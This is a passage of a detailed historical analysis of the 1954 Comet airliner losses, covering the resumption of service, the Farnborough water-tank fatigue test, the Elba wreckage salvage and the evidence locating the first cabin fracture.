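One accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If losses occur at random and independently, one loss in 25,000 hours is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere from one in about 4,500 hours to one in nearly a million. The count was also uncertain, because the Air Safety Board could not exclude a common cause for the Elba and Calcutta losses. With two losses instead of one, the answer in the example falls to one in 31,250 hours.

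The figure of 60 per cent is even less reliable. It has to be the probability that the modifications removed the real cause, not the share of listed causes they addressed. Fixing five of six listed causes does not help if the real cause was the sixth or was not on the list. The Comet's modifications did not address fatigue at the cabin openings, so the correct figure for that cause was zero.

The calculation also assumes that each hour of flying is equally dangerous. That might be reasonable for gusts, but a fatigue crack grows with use, so the danger increases as the fleet ages. The future accident rate would then be higher than the past one, even if the airline flew and maintained its aircraft as before.

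### Whether the decision was defensible

The chapter on responsibility in Lord Cohen's Elba report deals mainly with de Havilland's design and testing, and does not criticise the resumption of service. Cohen recorded that nobody at the inquiry suggested that any party had wilfully taken unnecessary risks. The case for the decision is largely that it followed normal practice. One unexplained loss did not oblige the authorities to ground an aircraft type, and BOAC had done more than the law required by suspending services. BOAC had also carried out an expensive programme of work on possible causes for which it had little or no direct evidence.

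BOAC could also argue that waiting for wreckage might achieve nothing. Lord Cohen noted that the Navy eventually recovered far more than anyone in March had expected. If the officials expected the search to yield only a few more fragments, they could reasonably fear that the Comets would stay grounded indefinitely with the cause unknown.

The main objection is that nobody had shown that the cause was on the committee's list. The Spectator's *The Comet* (1954) had praised BOAC's suspension in January but warned that any explanation was speculation until investigators had salvaged and thoroughly examined the wreckage. They had not done so by March. The centre section of the wing, with all four engines, had been recovered only eight days before the first resumed flight, which suggests that the search was not exhausted. BOAC had a particular fault to look for when it withdrew its Stratocruisers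 a year earlier over suspected engine seizures, but it had none with the Comet. After the second crash, The Spectator described this gap in knowledge as the critical matter.

A longer suspension would have prevented the Naples loss, but it might not have revealed the cause quickly. The RAE turned to cabin fatigue chiefly because there had been two similar accidents, and it might have taken much longer to do so after only one. This makes it harder to say how long BOAC should have waited, but it does not strengthen the case for resuming flights. The boards took the thorough precautions as evidence that the aircraft was safe, but thorough work on the wrong parts could not make it safe. The decision was understandable by the standards of 1954, but the reasoning behind it was weak even given what people knew then.

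### The loss off Naples

On the evening of 8 April, the Naples aircraft was flying from Rome to Cairo on charter to South African Airways, with 21 people on board. According to Lord Cohen, it disappeared at about the same height as the Elba aircraft and about as long after leaving Rome. BOAC suspended its Comet services again that night. Lennox-Boyd reported the loss to the Commons the next day and reminded members that he had given the return to service his "full concurrence", according to Hansard (1954).

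This time the Government acted too, and on 12 April the parliamentary secretary, John Profumo, announced that Lennox-Boyd had withdrawn the certificate of airworthiness from all Comets after consulting both boards and BOAC's chairman. Hansard (1954) records that searchers had found five bodies and a small amount of wreckage about 70 miles south of Naples. The sea there was 520 fathoms (more than 3,000 ft) deep, compared with 70 to 100 fathoms where the Navy was working off Elba, and Profumo said that salvage was impossible. Because there was so little wreckage, the court could later conclude only that it was "at least possible" that the two accidents had the same cause, as summarised in Hansard (1955).

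The second loss changed the investigation, because two break-ups in such similar circumstances, near the top of a climb, suggested a weakness in the type rather than an unusual fault in one aircraft. Both aircraft had also come from Rome, which was another possible link. One member of Parliament asked whether the inquiry would look into security at the airport, and Profumo could not rule out sabotage.

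The Naples aircraft had flown after the Abell Committee's modifications, and the RAE thought that this seemed to rule out many of the possible causes on the committee's list. That was probably too strong, since a modification can fail to fix the fault it is meant for. But each of those causes was now less likely, which made fatigue in the cabin, which the committee had made no change to guard against, more likely. The Minister of Supply, who controlled the RAE, told its director, Arnold Hall, to investigate the whole problem with all the resources he had.

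## The water-tank test at Farnborough

On 18 April 1954, ten days after the Naples loss, Arnold Hall decided that the RAE should repeatedly load and unload a complete Comet cabin until it failed. The RAE used G-ALYU (Yoke Uncle), which had flown 3,521 hours with BOAC and made 1,230 pressurised flights, about as much use as the Elba aircraft had seen when it broke up. The cabin failed from fatigue after the equivalent of another 1,830 flights, in total less than a third of the life de Havilland had expected.

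### Hall's decision

According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, the RAE turned to cabin fatigue chiefly because of the similarity of the two losses and the modifications made between them. The wreckage had little influence on the decision, since the front of the Elba aircraft's cabin had reached Farnborough only three days earlier.

Hall did not yet think he had found the cause. He told the Cohen inquiry that the test was one of several lines of investigation, and that he had felt it necessary to study every possible cause in detail. The RAE also tested the strength of the tailplane, looked for ways the fuel tanks or cabin might explode, and built a simulator to see whether the controls could lead a pilot into trouble. Another Comet, G-ANAV, made test flights without cabin pressure to study flutter and other problems that engineers could investigate only in the air. According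 to the newsreel script *Testing the Comet* (1954), twenty scientists took part in these flights, and one of them, Anne Burns, made forty.

The tank test had an advantage over the Abell Committee's method, which worked only if a member thought of the right fault. If the cabin was prone to fatigue, repeated loading would expose the weak point without anyone having to guess where it was. The RAE did not measure the stress at the likely places beforehand, because there were so many that fitting the gauges would have taken a long time. Hall still had to guess the kind of fault, since the tank could not reveal a defect in the autopilot or a fire risk in the engines.

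### Why the cabin was full of water and under water

Engineers normally tested pressure cabins much as they tested boilers, by filling them with water and pumping in more until the pressure reached the level they wanted. Water barely compresses, so it stores very little energy. When the skin splits, the pressure falls as soon as a little water escapes, and the damage is usually small enough for engineers to see where it began, repair the structure and test it again. Compressed air would keep expanding through the split and tear the cabin apart.

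Lord Cohen compared the bursting of an air-filled Comet cabin to the explosion of a 500 lb bomb. Such a burst would have been dangerous and would almost certainly have destroyed the evidence of where the failure started. The FAA explains the water tank as a safety measure, but preserving that evidence was at least as important to an investigation.

The comparison with a bomb seems exaggerated, although the argument for water does not depend on it. Atkinson and colleagues give the cabin's length as 70 ft, so a cylinder of that length and the Comet's diameter holds about 5,800 cubic feet. A common upper estimate for the energy released by a bursting gas vessel is:

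energy = excess pressure × volume / 0.4

At working pressure this gives about 17 million foot-pounds of energy, equivalent to roughly 12 lb of TNT. A 500 lb bomb usually held more than 100 lb of explosive.

The stored energy can also be estimated for water. According to the newsreel script *Comet Inquiry*, bringing the full cabin up to flight pressure took an extra hundred gallons. Compression of the water would account for only about one of those gallons, and most of the rest presumably filled the space created as the pressure stretched the skin. The energy stored in stretching the skin is half the pressure multiplied by the added volume, or about 9,500 foot-pounds. That is equivalent to about a tenth of an ounce of TNT, and nearly 2,000 times less than the estimate for air.

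The weight of the water creates a different problem. Filling the cabin takes about 5,800 cubic feet of water, which weighs some 160 tons, more than three times the maximum weight of a loaded Comet. Water pressure would also increase with depth, so the bottom of the cabin would carry about 4.4 lb per square inch more than the top. This difference is over half the working pressure, and nothing like it occurs in flight.

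The solution was to put the whole cabin under water. Water pressure increases with depth at the same rate inside and outside the cabin, so the pressure difference across the skin was the same at every height. The operators filled the tank and the cabin together to keep the water levels equal, then raised the cabin pressure by pumping in water from the tank.

The tank took only a few weeks to build. De Havilland and the firms that built it worked closely with the RAE, and the repeated loadings began early in June. The tank was a steel box 112 ft long, 20 ft wide and 16 ft deep. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the wings stuck out through the sides, with rubber packing to keep the water in. Time gives the height as 60 ft, probably a mistake for 16. The newsreels give the tank's capacity as 200,000 gallons, which fits a depth of 16 ft. At 60 ft, it would have held more than 800,000.

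### A three-hour flight in five minutes

For each simulated flight, the pumps raised the cabin to its working pressure once and then released the pressure, while hydraulic jacks bent the wings up and down to imitate the gusts an aircraft normally meets. The wings pass these loads into the fuselage, so testing the cabin with pressure alone would have left out some of the stress it bears in service.

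Gusts may have affected the cabin more than the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation suggests. It describes their effect as generally small compared with that of pressure, but when the RAE later tested a sister aircraft under pressure alone, the cabin took about twice as many cycles to reach its first failure. Atkinson and colleagues thought the missing loads were part of the reason.

Each cycle took about five minutes and represented a three-hour flight. This shortcut was reasonable because fatigue depends mainly on the size and number of the loads, and much less on how long each one lasts. The 1,830 cycles took about six and a half days of pumping. At the rate BOAC had flown the Elba aircraft, the same number of flights would have taken about two and a half years.

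After roughly every 1,000 simulated flights, the test team gave the cabin a proof test at 1⅓P, or 11 lb per square inch. The official report does not explain the interval, but the tests were probably meant to reproduce the treatment Comets received in service. Both lost aircraft had undergone the same test, the Elba aircraft after its door repair, when it had made about 1,100 flights, and the Naples aircraft on 15 February 1954, seven weeks before it crashed.

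### The failure at the escape hatch

The cabin failed during one of the proof tests, when the pressure reached 10.4 lb per square inch. The split started at a corner of the forward escape hatch on the left side. The hatch contained a window, which is why accounts differ on whether the cabin failed at a window or a hatch. It was larger than the ordinary cabin windows, at 19 by 21.5 inches, and its corners had a radius of 4 inches instead of 3.

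The damage was extensive, but investigators could still interpret it, as they had intended when they chose water. The window stayed in place while its frame sprang outwards at the bottom corners. The skin tore along lines of rivets, and the RAE could mark on a diagram which way each part of it had moved. Investigators found fatigue around a rivet hole where the failure began, and small fatigue cracks at the edge of another hole nearby.

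They also found that algae in the water had stained part of the broken surface, which meant that water had been getting into a crack there before the skin tore. Lord Cohen concluded that the crack had survived several pressurisations before it spread. The proof test had therefore broken a cabin that already had a fatigue crack, rather than simply overloading sound metal. The stain could not show when the crack began, because no algae could have marked it during the aircraft's years with BOAC.

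By the time the hatch failed, fatigue cracks had also formed at several windows in the section of the cabin over the wing, according to Atkinson and colleagues. This pattern suggested a weakness in the design, which other Comets would share, rather than a single fault such as a badly drilled hole.

Published figures for the life of the cabin differ, mostly because they count different things. The RAE's photographs of the damage give the total as 3,057 flights, which the main text of the official report rounds to 3,060. Both figures include the 1,230 flights with BOAC. *Testing the Comet* wrongly attributes all of the roughly 3,000 flights to the tank. *Time* gives 9,000 hours, which is 3,000 flights of three hours each. *Comet Inquiry* gives 15,000 hours, which would be 5,000 flights and probably includes further testing after de Havilland repaired the hatch.

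### Whether the extra pressure mattered

The test cabin broke at 26 per cent above its working pressure, a pressure the controls and safety valve should have prevented in flight. Lord Cohen did not think this was significant, because he believed a few more cycles at normal pressure would have produced much the same break.

A rough calculation suggests that "a few" was optimistic but that he was right about the result. By the square-root rule used earlier for the Calcutta aircraft, a crack that bursts the cabin at 10.4 lb per square inch must grow about 59 per cent longer to burst it at the working pressure of 8.25. In the sister aircraft, a crack at the same hatch became critical at working pressure when it was 2.75 inches long. On that basis, the crack in the tank aircraft was about 1.7 inches long when the cabin burst, and would have had to grow about another inch to burst it at working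 pressure.

Cracks in the sister aircraft took about 500 cycles to grow their first inch, and one the RAE measured in the tank aircraft grew two to six times as fast. At that rate, the extra inch would have taken about 80 to 250 more flights. That is less than a tenth of the cabin's total life, so even without the proof test, the already weak cabin would have failed after little more than 3,000 flights.

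### What the tank left out

The test left out some of the loads that wear out a cabin. Irregular airflow, the engines and their exhaust make the structure vibrate, and take-off and landing add further varying loads. The RAE did not try to include these loads because it could not give them precise values.

All of them add to the fatigue in a real aircraft, so a cabin in service should fail sooner than one in the tank. Percy Walker, the head of the RAE's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the test might be equivalent to about 2,500 in practice. The inquiry's report gives no calculation for this figure, and Lord Cohen accepted that nobody could do more than estimate the size of the effect.

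It is possible to work out what Walker's figure implies about the test. The tank aircraft's 1,230 flights with BOAC were real, and had already exposed the cabin to all of the missing loads. Any correction should therefore apply only to the 1,830 simulated flights. If fatigue damage adds up in proportion to the number of flights, and each simulated flight did a fraction *f* of the damage of a real one, then:

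1,230 + 1,830*f* = 2,500

This gives *f* as about 0.69, so on Walker's estimate the tank did roughly 70 per cent as much damage as real flying. That seems plausible, but the direction of the correction is much better established than its size. The estimate also made the result more worrying for the fleet, because the tank test had probably made the cabin seem more durable than it was.

### From the tank aircraft to the Elba aircraft

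According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, cabin fatigue began to dominate the investigation after the failure. The other work continued throughout the summer and revealed several faults that needed attention, including the wing's low resistance to fatigue, but little that could explain the accidents.

The tank test established that a Comet cabin could fail from fatigue early in its expected life. The idea had been dismissed mainly because de Havilland's own test section had survived 18,000 loadings. The complete cabin in the tank, which had an ordinary service history, failed after about a sixth as many. Nobody could safely rely on the longer life after that, even without knowing why the two results differed.

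But the test could not show that the Elba aircraft had failed in this way. If a bomb or a fault in the controls had destroyed the Elba aircraft, the tank aircraft would still have split at the same hatch after the same number of flights. The Elba and Naples aircraft had also made far fewer pressurised flights than the tank aircraft. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 and the Naples aircraft 900, about 42 and 29 per cent of the tank aircraft's total. Walker's correction raises these figures to 52 and 36 per cent. Two such early failures were possible because fatigue life varies widely, but one test could not establish how likely they were.

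Walker told the inquiry that, considering the known failures, the total flying life of Comet cabins would be "very short indeed", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*. Under questioning, he agreed that the underwater tests had produced no cabin failure before the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. The two answers are compatible if the known failures he considered included the crashes. But using the crashes to show that cabins had short lives assumes that fatigue caused the crashes, so those short lives cannot also be separate evidence of the cause. Walker later described the result more cautiously in *Pressure-cabin Fatigue* (1956), as an indication that cabin fatigue could be more critical than generally supposed.

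In July, FlightGlobal's *Comet Investigation* reported unofficial statements that the Farnborough test had explained all three Comet disasters, presumably including the one near Calcutta. The Ministry of Supply would not confirm them. Its caution was justified, because the RAE did not yet have a fatigue crack from the Elba aircraft to compare with the one in the tank. The part of the cabin roof that would provide it was still on the sea bed.

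## The wreckage from the sea off Elba and the search for the first fracture

The Navy began searching for the Elba aircraft in January 1954, five months before the cabin of the Comet in the test tank failed. The wreckage it raised over the following months was strong evidence against fire and engine failure, two of the possible causes on the Abell Committee's list. But nobody found the part of the cabin that had split first until August, after the tank test had ended.

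### The salvage

Commander Charles Forsberg, the Mediterranean Fleet's salvage officer, ran the search. The dockyard at Malta adapted two vessels, HMS Barhill and Sea Salvor, in less than a fortnight. The equipment from England included an observation chamber and a grab with eight teeth. HMS Wakeful carried underwater television, which the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation says nobody had used for this purpose before. The three ships arrived off Elba on 25 January and worked in 420 to 600 ft of water.

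Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017) reproduces a picture of the fuselage wreckage from the Admiralty Research Laboratory's Pye television system. According to Historical RFA's *The crash of BOAC Comet Yoke Peter and RFA Sea Salvor*, the searchers mistook a freighter sunk in the First World War for part of the fuselage, and a woman's face on the television screen turned out to belong to an ancient statue. The cameras first located something on the seabed on 12 February, 18 days after the ships arrived.

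The main pieces came up over the next six months:

| Part of the aircraft | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Floating wreckage | From 10 January |
| Rear pressure dome and parts of the rear fuselage | 22 February |
| Centre section of the wing, with the engines | 15 March |
| Front fuselage | 3 April |
| Part of the right outer wing, and the tail unit | May |
| Fin, and a piece from the left side of the centre fuselage | June |
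| Roof panel with the ADF windows | 12 August |

By the end of August the searchers had raised about 70 per cent of the aircraft by empty weight, including about 70 per cent of the structure, 80 per cent of the engines and their equipment, and 50 per cent of the other equipment. Historical RFA says over 70 per cent had been raised by 9 April, but that is hard to believe because the tail and both outer wings were still on the sea bed then.

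Lord Cohen thought it remarkable that the sea water and the salvage work had done so little damage to the wreckage. This was fortunate, because the investigators would rely on scratches, flecks of paint and the edges of torn metal. At Farnborough, the RAE's accident investigation section under Eric Ripley sorted the pieces as they arrived and rebuilt the fuselage and tail.

### The injuries

The bodies were among the first evidence to reach land. Learning on Screen's *Scientists Probe Comet Mystery*, a newsreel script from soon after the loss, describes a particularly close examination of the 15 bodies and the passengers' belongings. It also reports that sabotage had become a possibility.

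The Pisa pathologists had found injuries from explosive decompression and burns that came after death. They also thought the victims had probably struck the front part of the fuselage, perhaps near the section above the engines. The Comet's engines were inside the wing close to the fuselage, so this fits well with the eventual finding about where the cabin burst, although injuries can only give a rough location.

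The RAE built a model cabin from transparent Perspex, with seats and dummy passengers, to see how a burst would throw people about. It pumped in air until the cabin burst and photographed the result with a high-speed camera. Hall described the experiment to the Cohen inquiry in October, according to Papers Past's *Comet Crash Inquiry*, and the court saw photographs of the air blasting the dummies out.

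A bomb, excessive air pressure or a fatigue crack would each have caused a sudden decompression, so the injuries could not show which had occurred. The RAE looked for signs of a bomb and found none.

All 15 bodies had burns, which is slightly hard to explain because the fire damaged only the centre part of the wing. Burning fuel around the wing, in the air or on the water, might be the reason, but that is a guess. Doctors continued to find the injuries useful. *Comet aircraft crashes*, Wellcome Collection's catalogue of papers that belonged to Air Marshal Sir Harold Whittingham, lists two *Lancet* articles on interpreting the injuries in the 1954 losses and another Comet disaster in 1967.

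### The engines

The centre section of the wing at first seemed to support the idea of an engine failure. It still held all four Ghost engines, but No. 2, the inner engine on the left, had lost its turbine disc, which was heavy enough that it could cut through a fuselage if it came loose at full speed. The shaft had broken near the hub that held the disc. The disc had gone out through a large gash in the exhaust cone and was never found.

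Eric Moult, the chief engineer of de Havilland's engine company, told the inquiry he thought the No. 2 engine's disc had come off after the aircraft began to break up, because neither the disc nor a blade had gone through the ring around the turbine. He also pointed out that the other three engines still had their discs and all their blades, but their hubs had cracked where No. 2's had broken, and all three were about to fail. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for four engines to develop the same fault at the same moment, so the cause was probably outside them.

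The company concluded that the whole wing had suddenly pitched nose-down while the engines were running. A turbine is a gyroscope, and when something tilts its axis, the spinning disc bends the shaft at right angles to the tilt. The size of this bending effect, or couple, is:

couple = moment of inertia × speed of spin × rate of tilt

An airliner in ordinary flight tilts by a few degrees per second at most. At 180 degrees per second, the gyroscopic couple on the engine shafts is 60 times what it is at 3 degrees per second. Because the wing pitched downwards, the couple should have bent the shafts sideways and made the discs rub against the parts around them in predictable places. The engineers found rubbing marks in those places on every engine.

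The engineers then tried to reproduce the damage. They hung a Ghost engine from a pivot to swing like a pendulum, ran it at normal speed, pulled it up to one side and let go. Its weight and the thrust of the jet swung it down, and the engineers could make it turn faster by releasing it from a greater height. When it reached nearly 180 degrees per second, which would turn the wing upside down in about a second, the hub broke. The engine then slowed and stopped without much further damage. The break was the same type as the one in No. 2, and the other signs also matched.

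The engines kept running briefly after the wing pitched, possibly for a few hundred revolutions, or about two seconds at the Ghost's full speed of roughly 10,000 revolutions per minute. The ridges that transmit power along the turbine shafts were not deformed, so the engines had probably stopped turning before they hit the water. Most of the impact damage was on the engines' upper side, consistent with other evidence that the wing had landed upside down.

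The RAE did not investigate the engines, so this part of the case came from the company that made them. That calls for some caution, but the argument holds up well without trusting the company's judgment. If No. 2 had failed first and wrecked the cabin, causing the wing to pitch, which cracked the other three hubs, it would have had to fail, for a separate reason, in just the way that the pitching later damaged the others. Lord Cohen accepted Moult's conclusion.

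### The fire and the fall

The Abell Committee had considered fire the most likely cause of the loss. A fierce fire had burned the centre part of the wing but almost nothing else in the wreckage. The outer wings and the front and rear of the cabin were unburned, which suggests that they had broken away before the fire started.

From the condition of the burnt metal, the RAE estimated that the fire had lasted about three minutes. Calculations and model tests gave a similar time for the centre section to fall from 30,000 ft, the height at which the RAE thought the aircraft had broken up. The average speed would have been:

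30,000 ft / 180 seconds = 167 ft per second, or about 114 mph

This is more than three times the speed implied by the reported times of the last radio message and the crash. If the aircraft broke up when its radio went silent, the witnesses' estimate was several minutes too late.

An estimate of about three minutes is too rough to rule out a few seconds of fire before the break-up. The pattern of burning is better evidence, because a fire that started in flight and destroyed the aircraft should have left some trace on the parts that came off. The pattern also helped investigators assess a defect that the RAE had found in the Comet, which could let fuel from the tank vents collect near the jet pipes, where there were no fire detectors. Lord Cohen was satisfied that the defect had not caused the Elba loss, because the fire started after the cabin broke up.

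The RAE could also work out how each large piece had hit the sea, because the water crushed whichever side struck first. The whole underside of the front fuselage was crushed. The rear fuselage had come down open end first, with the tail still attached, and the water entering it had an effect like an explosion. In the Calcutta crash the tailplane had broken first, so the Elba crash was clearly a different kind of accident.

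Most of the large pieces lay in a small area. The investigators concluded that the aircraft had come down in a few big sections, one of them on fire, which matched what a farmer on Elba had seen.

To test this, the RAE built models of the Comet in light wood at 1/36 of full size. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, researchers launched them at the appropriate speed from a kite balloon, at a height reduced to the same scale, which is about 830 ft for a break-up at 30,000 ft. Each model came apart near the wing, where the RAE suspected the cabin had failed, and shed its outer wings. The pieces fell as the investigators had deduced from the wreckage, and would have made a similar pattern on the sea bed.

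A model falls realistically only if its weight and speed are also to scale. Under the usual rules, speeds and times are divided by the square root of 36, so the three-minute fall takes 30 seconds. Weight is divided by the cube of 36, so a model of a fully loaded Comet should weigh about 2.3 lb. But the air near the ground is about 2.7 times as dense as at 30,000 ft, so a model would have to weigh about 6 lb to match the start of the fall. No single model could match the whole fall, so the tests could give only an approximate pattern.

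The more important limitation is that the RAE had chosen where the models would break. The tests showed that a failure near the wing could produce the wreckage found off Elba, but they could not show that the cabin had failed first.

### The missing roof

The RAE had recovered much of the cabin over the wing, but a section of the roof was missing. At first it seemed unlikely that any more useful wreckage would come up.

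The investigators then reviewed the flight and the positions of the wreckage again. When the cabin burst, it had probably thrown some fairly large pieces clear, and these might have landed well away from the rest. A light panel loses its forward speed much sooner than a heavy wing with four engines, so it falls further back along the flight path. This is presumably why the RAE decided to search back along the aircraft's track towards Rome.

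The new search began on 6 July and covered an area several miles long. The sea bed dropped steeply in that direction, so trawling was the only practical method. On 12 August the searchers recovered a piece of the cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat had found. It came from the centre line, roughly above the front spar of the wing (the main beam along its forward part), and contained both ADF windows. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* gives the size of the piece on its display stand as about 8 ft by 5 ft.

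According to the official dates, the windows were recovered 37 days after the search area changed, not "within hours" as the FAA writes. Lord Cohen attributed the decision to move the search to the review of the flight and the wreckage. The FAA credits the model tests with showing where to look, and they may have helped.

Finding a roof panel where the RAE expected one supported the theory that the cabin had burst in the air. A bomb could have left the panel in the same place, so the investigators had to examine the metal for evidence of fatigue.

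### The paint marks on the wings

Along with the panel, the RAE received part of the left aileron, a control surface on the rear edge of the wing. It also received part of a boundary layer fence, an upright plate that helps control the airflow over the wing. The marks on these pieces and on the rest of the wing gave the best evidence of the order in which the aircraft broke up.

The outside of the cabin had a blue band, and the upper surface of the left wing had many traces of blue paint, with some yellow and white. The investigators matched one mark on the wing to the broken edge of the blue band on a piece of cabin wall that contained an escape hatch, so the wall must have torn before it hit the wing.

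The wing was still in one piece when pieces of the cabin struck it. On the right side, scores and black impact marks crossed the line where the outer wing later broke off. On the left, heavy scoring with blue paint continued over the edge of a fracture. The pieces could hardly have made marks that continued across the breaks if the wings had already broken.

The wing fence showed that the debris had come from the fuselage and travelled outwards over the wing. Its inner face, towards the fuselage, had scores and paint traces running from the wing surface to the top edge. Its joints contained particles of fibreglass and wood, probably from the cabin floor. The outer face had no comparable damage.

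Lord Cohen wrote that the pattern was "consistent only with the whole wing having been intact" when pieces of the cabin struck it. He concluded that the cabin had burst near the front spar while the aircraft was flying more or less normally. This also ruled out the weak area around the wheel wells, which had worried the Abell Committee, as the site of the first fracture. The wings had broken further out, and only after the cabin burst.

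The RAE could now give the main order of events. The centre of the cabin burst first. The rear fuselage, the nose and the outer wings then broke away, all bending downwards, and the rest of the wing caught fire. This sequence fits the engine evidence well. Without its tail, the wing would have pitched nose-down, and the air striking its upper surface would have pushed the outer parts down. Historical RFA gives a more detailed sequence, in which the cockpit broke off after the wing tips, but the RAE's summary does not order the later failures in that much detail.

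Of the evidence from the sea, the paint marks seem the hardest to explain without a burst cabin. The injuries and the model tests were also consistent with one, but they left more room for other explanations. The marks could not show whether fatigue had weakened the cabin or too much pressure had burst a sound one, because either kind of burst would have thrown debris over the wings.

### The first fracture

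The investigators fitted the roof panel together with neighbouring pieces recovered earlier. The cabin had split along the top, roughly on the centre line, through corners of both ADF windows. They worked out from the torn edges that the fracture had run forwards and backwards from the area around the rear ADF window.

The wreckage also supported this location, because the area around the ADF windows was the only part of the recovered cabin over the wing that the burst itself had torn away. The rest had come down with the front fuselage, the wing or the rear fuselage. The split also ran lengthwise, and hoop stress tends to open lengthwise cracks. The RAE had considered whether violent loads on the tail could have broken the cabin, but thought they were unlikely to have started a break there. Some of the skin around the windows was never found, so the full extent of the first split remains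 uncertain.

Lord Cohen accepted the RAE's conclusion that the first fracture was near the rear ADF window. He wrote that nobody could establish with certainty exactly where it began, but he thought it had probably started near the window's right rear corner, at the edge of a countersunk bolt hole. Experts who examined the metal there had found signs of fatigue.

Fatigue takes many loadings to develop, so a single violent event such as a bomb or a surge of pressure would not have produced those signs. A crack must have been growing at the bolt hole before the last flight. The FAA quotes a description of the panel as bearing the "unmistakable fingerprint of fatigue", which is a little stronger than what the court said.

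The only other starting point suggested was the opposite corner of the same window, at the front on the left. The fracture there passed through a small crack in the reinforcing plate, about 0.2 in long, which workers had accidentally made while building the aircraft. They had reported it to de Havilland's technical office, and a specialist had approved the usual treatment, drilling a small hole at each end of the crack.

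Drilling a hole at the tip of a crack was a recognised way to repair it. The tip is extremely sharp, so the stress there is very high. The hole replaces the tip with a round edge, which concentrates the stress much less. If the surrounding stress is low, the crack usually goes no further. At the corner of a Comet window, the surrounding stress was already high. The assessors thought the repair would otherwise have been satisfactory.

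The RAE reasonably suspected that the processes that had caused the drilled cracks might also have left others too small for anyone to notice. These smaller cracks could have made fatigue begin sooner.

No witness could identify fatigue at the drilled crack, so Lord Cohen considered the bolt hole the more probable starting point. He said he could not tell definitely which had failed first. His view seems right, but the lack of visible fatigue at the drilled crack is weaker evidence than the signs of it at the bolt hole, because short-lived fatigue can leave few visible signs.

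Later tests on the sister aircraft gave some further support to the idea that the fracture began at the bolt hole. The RAE's researchers followed nine cracks on that aircraft, seven at cabin windows and two at an escape hatch. According to the test report published by the FAA (2022), the cracks began at rivet holes near the corners rather than at the edges of the openings. Fastener holes were evidently a common place for fatigue to start in a Comet. But the drilled crack also ended in small holes near a corner, so the tests could not show which side of the Elba aircraft's window had failed first.

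## Why the maker's tests had passed the cabin

In 1953 de Havilland pressurised a section of Comet cabin about 18,000 times before it failed, roughly six times as many as the tank aircraft survived. The section lasted longer partly because the company had earlier loaded it to twice its working pressure. This left the metal at the window corners under compression, which protected it from fatigue. No Comet in service had this protection. The section also differed from a complete cabin in other respects, and normal variation in fatigue life may account for some of the gap.

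### The tests in order

De Havilland knew that the Comet went beyond previous experience and decided to test every part of the cabin structure. It built two test sections. The front one ran 26 ft from the nose almost to the front spar of the wing, and had typical windows, hatches and a door. The centre one was 24 ft long and covered the large cut-out for the wing. The company designed the cabin for 2½P, or about 20.6 lb per square inch, and then made these tests:

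| Test | Specimen | Pressure, lb per square inch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window panels | Panels about 3 ft square, each with a window | Up to nearly 20 | No failure |
| Static tests | Front and centre sections | Up to 16.5 (2P) | No failure |
| Early pressurisations | Front section | Slightly above 8.25 (P), 2,000 times | No failure |
| Repeated loading, July to September 1953 | Front section | About 8.25 (P), some 16,000 times | Fatigue failure at a window corner |

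De Havilland tested the cabin to 2P, twice its normal working pressure, partly because it believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue. It also wanted a larger margin against a sudden loss of pressure, because windows, doors and hatches had failed on earlier aircraft.

The 2,000 early pressurisations look like a fatigue test, but according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation de Havilland meant them only to show that the section was sound as a pressure vessel. The real fatigue test began in July 1953, when no Comet had flown more than 2,500 hours, or about 800 pressurised flights. (The FAA gives the section's life as 16,000 cycles, which leaves out the first 2,000.)

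The test ended when a fatigue failure started at a small defect in the skin at a window corner. De Havilland had seen the Comet's weakness in its own laboratory about four months before the Elba crash. But the company wanted the cabin to last 10,000 flights and the test section had lasted 18,000, so the failure looked like evidence of an ample margin.

### 28,000 or 43,000

De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 lb per square inch near the window corners at working pressure, less than half the alloy's breaking strength of about 65,000. Lord Cohen's assessors found that this figure was an average over 2 or 3 inches of skin. The company did not think any method could reliably predict the peak stress. It wanted a figure good enough to design a test specimen, and expected the test to reveal any mistake.

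After the hatch failed in the tank, the RAE glued strain gauges around several openings, including the matching hatch on the other side of the cabin. Each gauge was a fine wire whose electrical resistance rose as it stretched with the metal. The gauges could not sit right at the edge of the skin, so the RAE extrapolated from their readings and estimated the stress there at 43,000 pounds per square inch. Other known flight loads added 2,700, bringing the total to 45,700, or 70 per cent of the metal's breaking strength.

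The inquiry spent a good deal of time on the contrast between these figures and de Havilland's 28,000. The assessors thought a direct comparison misleading, because stress falls quickly with distance from a corner. Suppose that it falls in a straight line from 43,000 at the edge to the 14,100 that the hoop-stress formula gives for plain skin 3 inches away. The average over those 3 inches is:

(43,000 + 14,100) / 2 = 28,550

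The real curve is steeper near the edge, so the close match with 28,000 is partly luck, but both figures can apply to the same corner. The average stress is a reasonable guide to whether the skin will tear under a single load, because overstressed metal can pass some of its load to the metal around it, but it is a poor guide to fatigue, which can start at one small spot.

De Havilland distrusted the RAE's figure partly because it relied on extrapolation, but later measurements largely answer that objection. On the sister aircraft, Atkinson and colleagues measured 40,800 at a gauge near a window corner, without any extrapolation. Extending the readings to the edge gave 47,700. For the same window on three Comets, the edge figures ranged from 38,000 to 47,700. Hall's theoretical calculations for an opening of this shape in a pressurised cylinder gave a result of the same order. The assessors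 concluded that the true peak was probably over 40,000.

### The objection that the corner should have broken

The company's other objection was harder to dismiss. If the stress at the edge was 43,000 at working pressure, it should have been 86,000 at 2P, about 30 per cent more than the alloy can bear. Yet the test section had survived 2P.

Stress doubles with pressure only while the metal behaves like a spring. This alloy begins to stretch permanently at a stress of around 45,000, and beyond that point further stretching adds only a little more stress. Most of the skin around the corner is still springy, and it largely determines how far the metal at the corner can stretch.

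Aluminium alloys stretch elastically by about 0.1 per cent for every 10,000 lb per square inch of stress. If the corner had stayed elastic, the stress there would have reached 86,000 lb per square inch and the metal would have stretched by roughly 0.86 per cent. It yielded, so it stretched slightly more than that, and the stress probably levelled off at around 50,000. The specification for thicker sheet of the same alloy required it to stretch by at least 8 per cent before breaking, so even if the thin skin was less ductile, it could have stretched much further without breaking.

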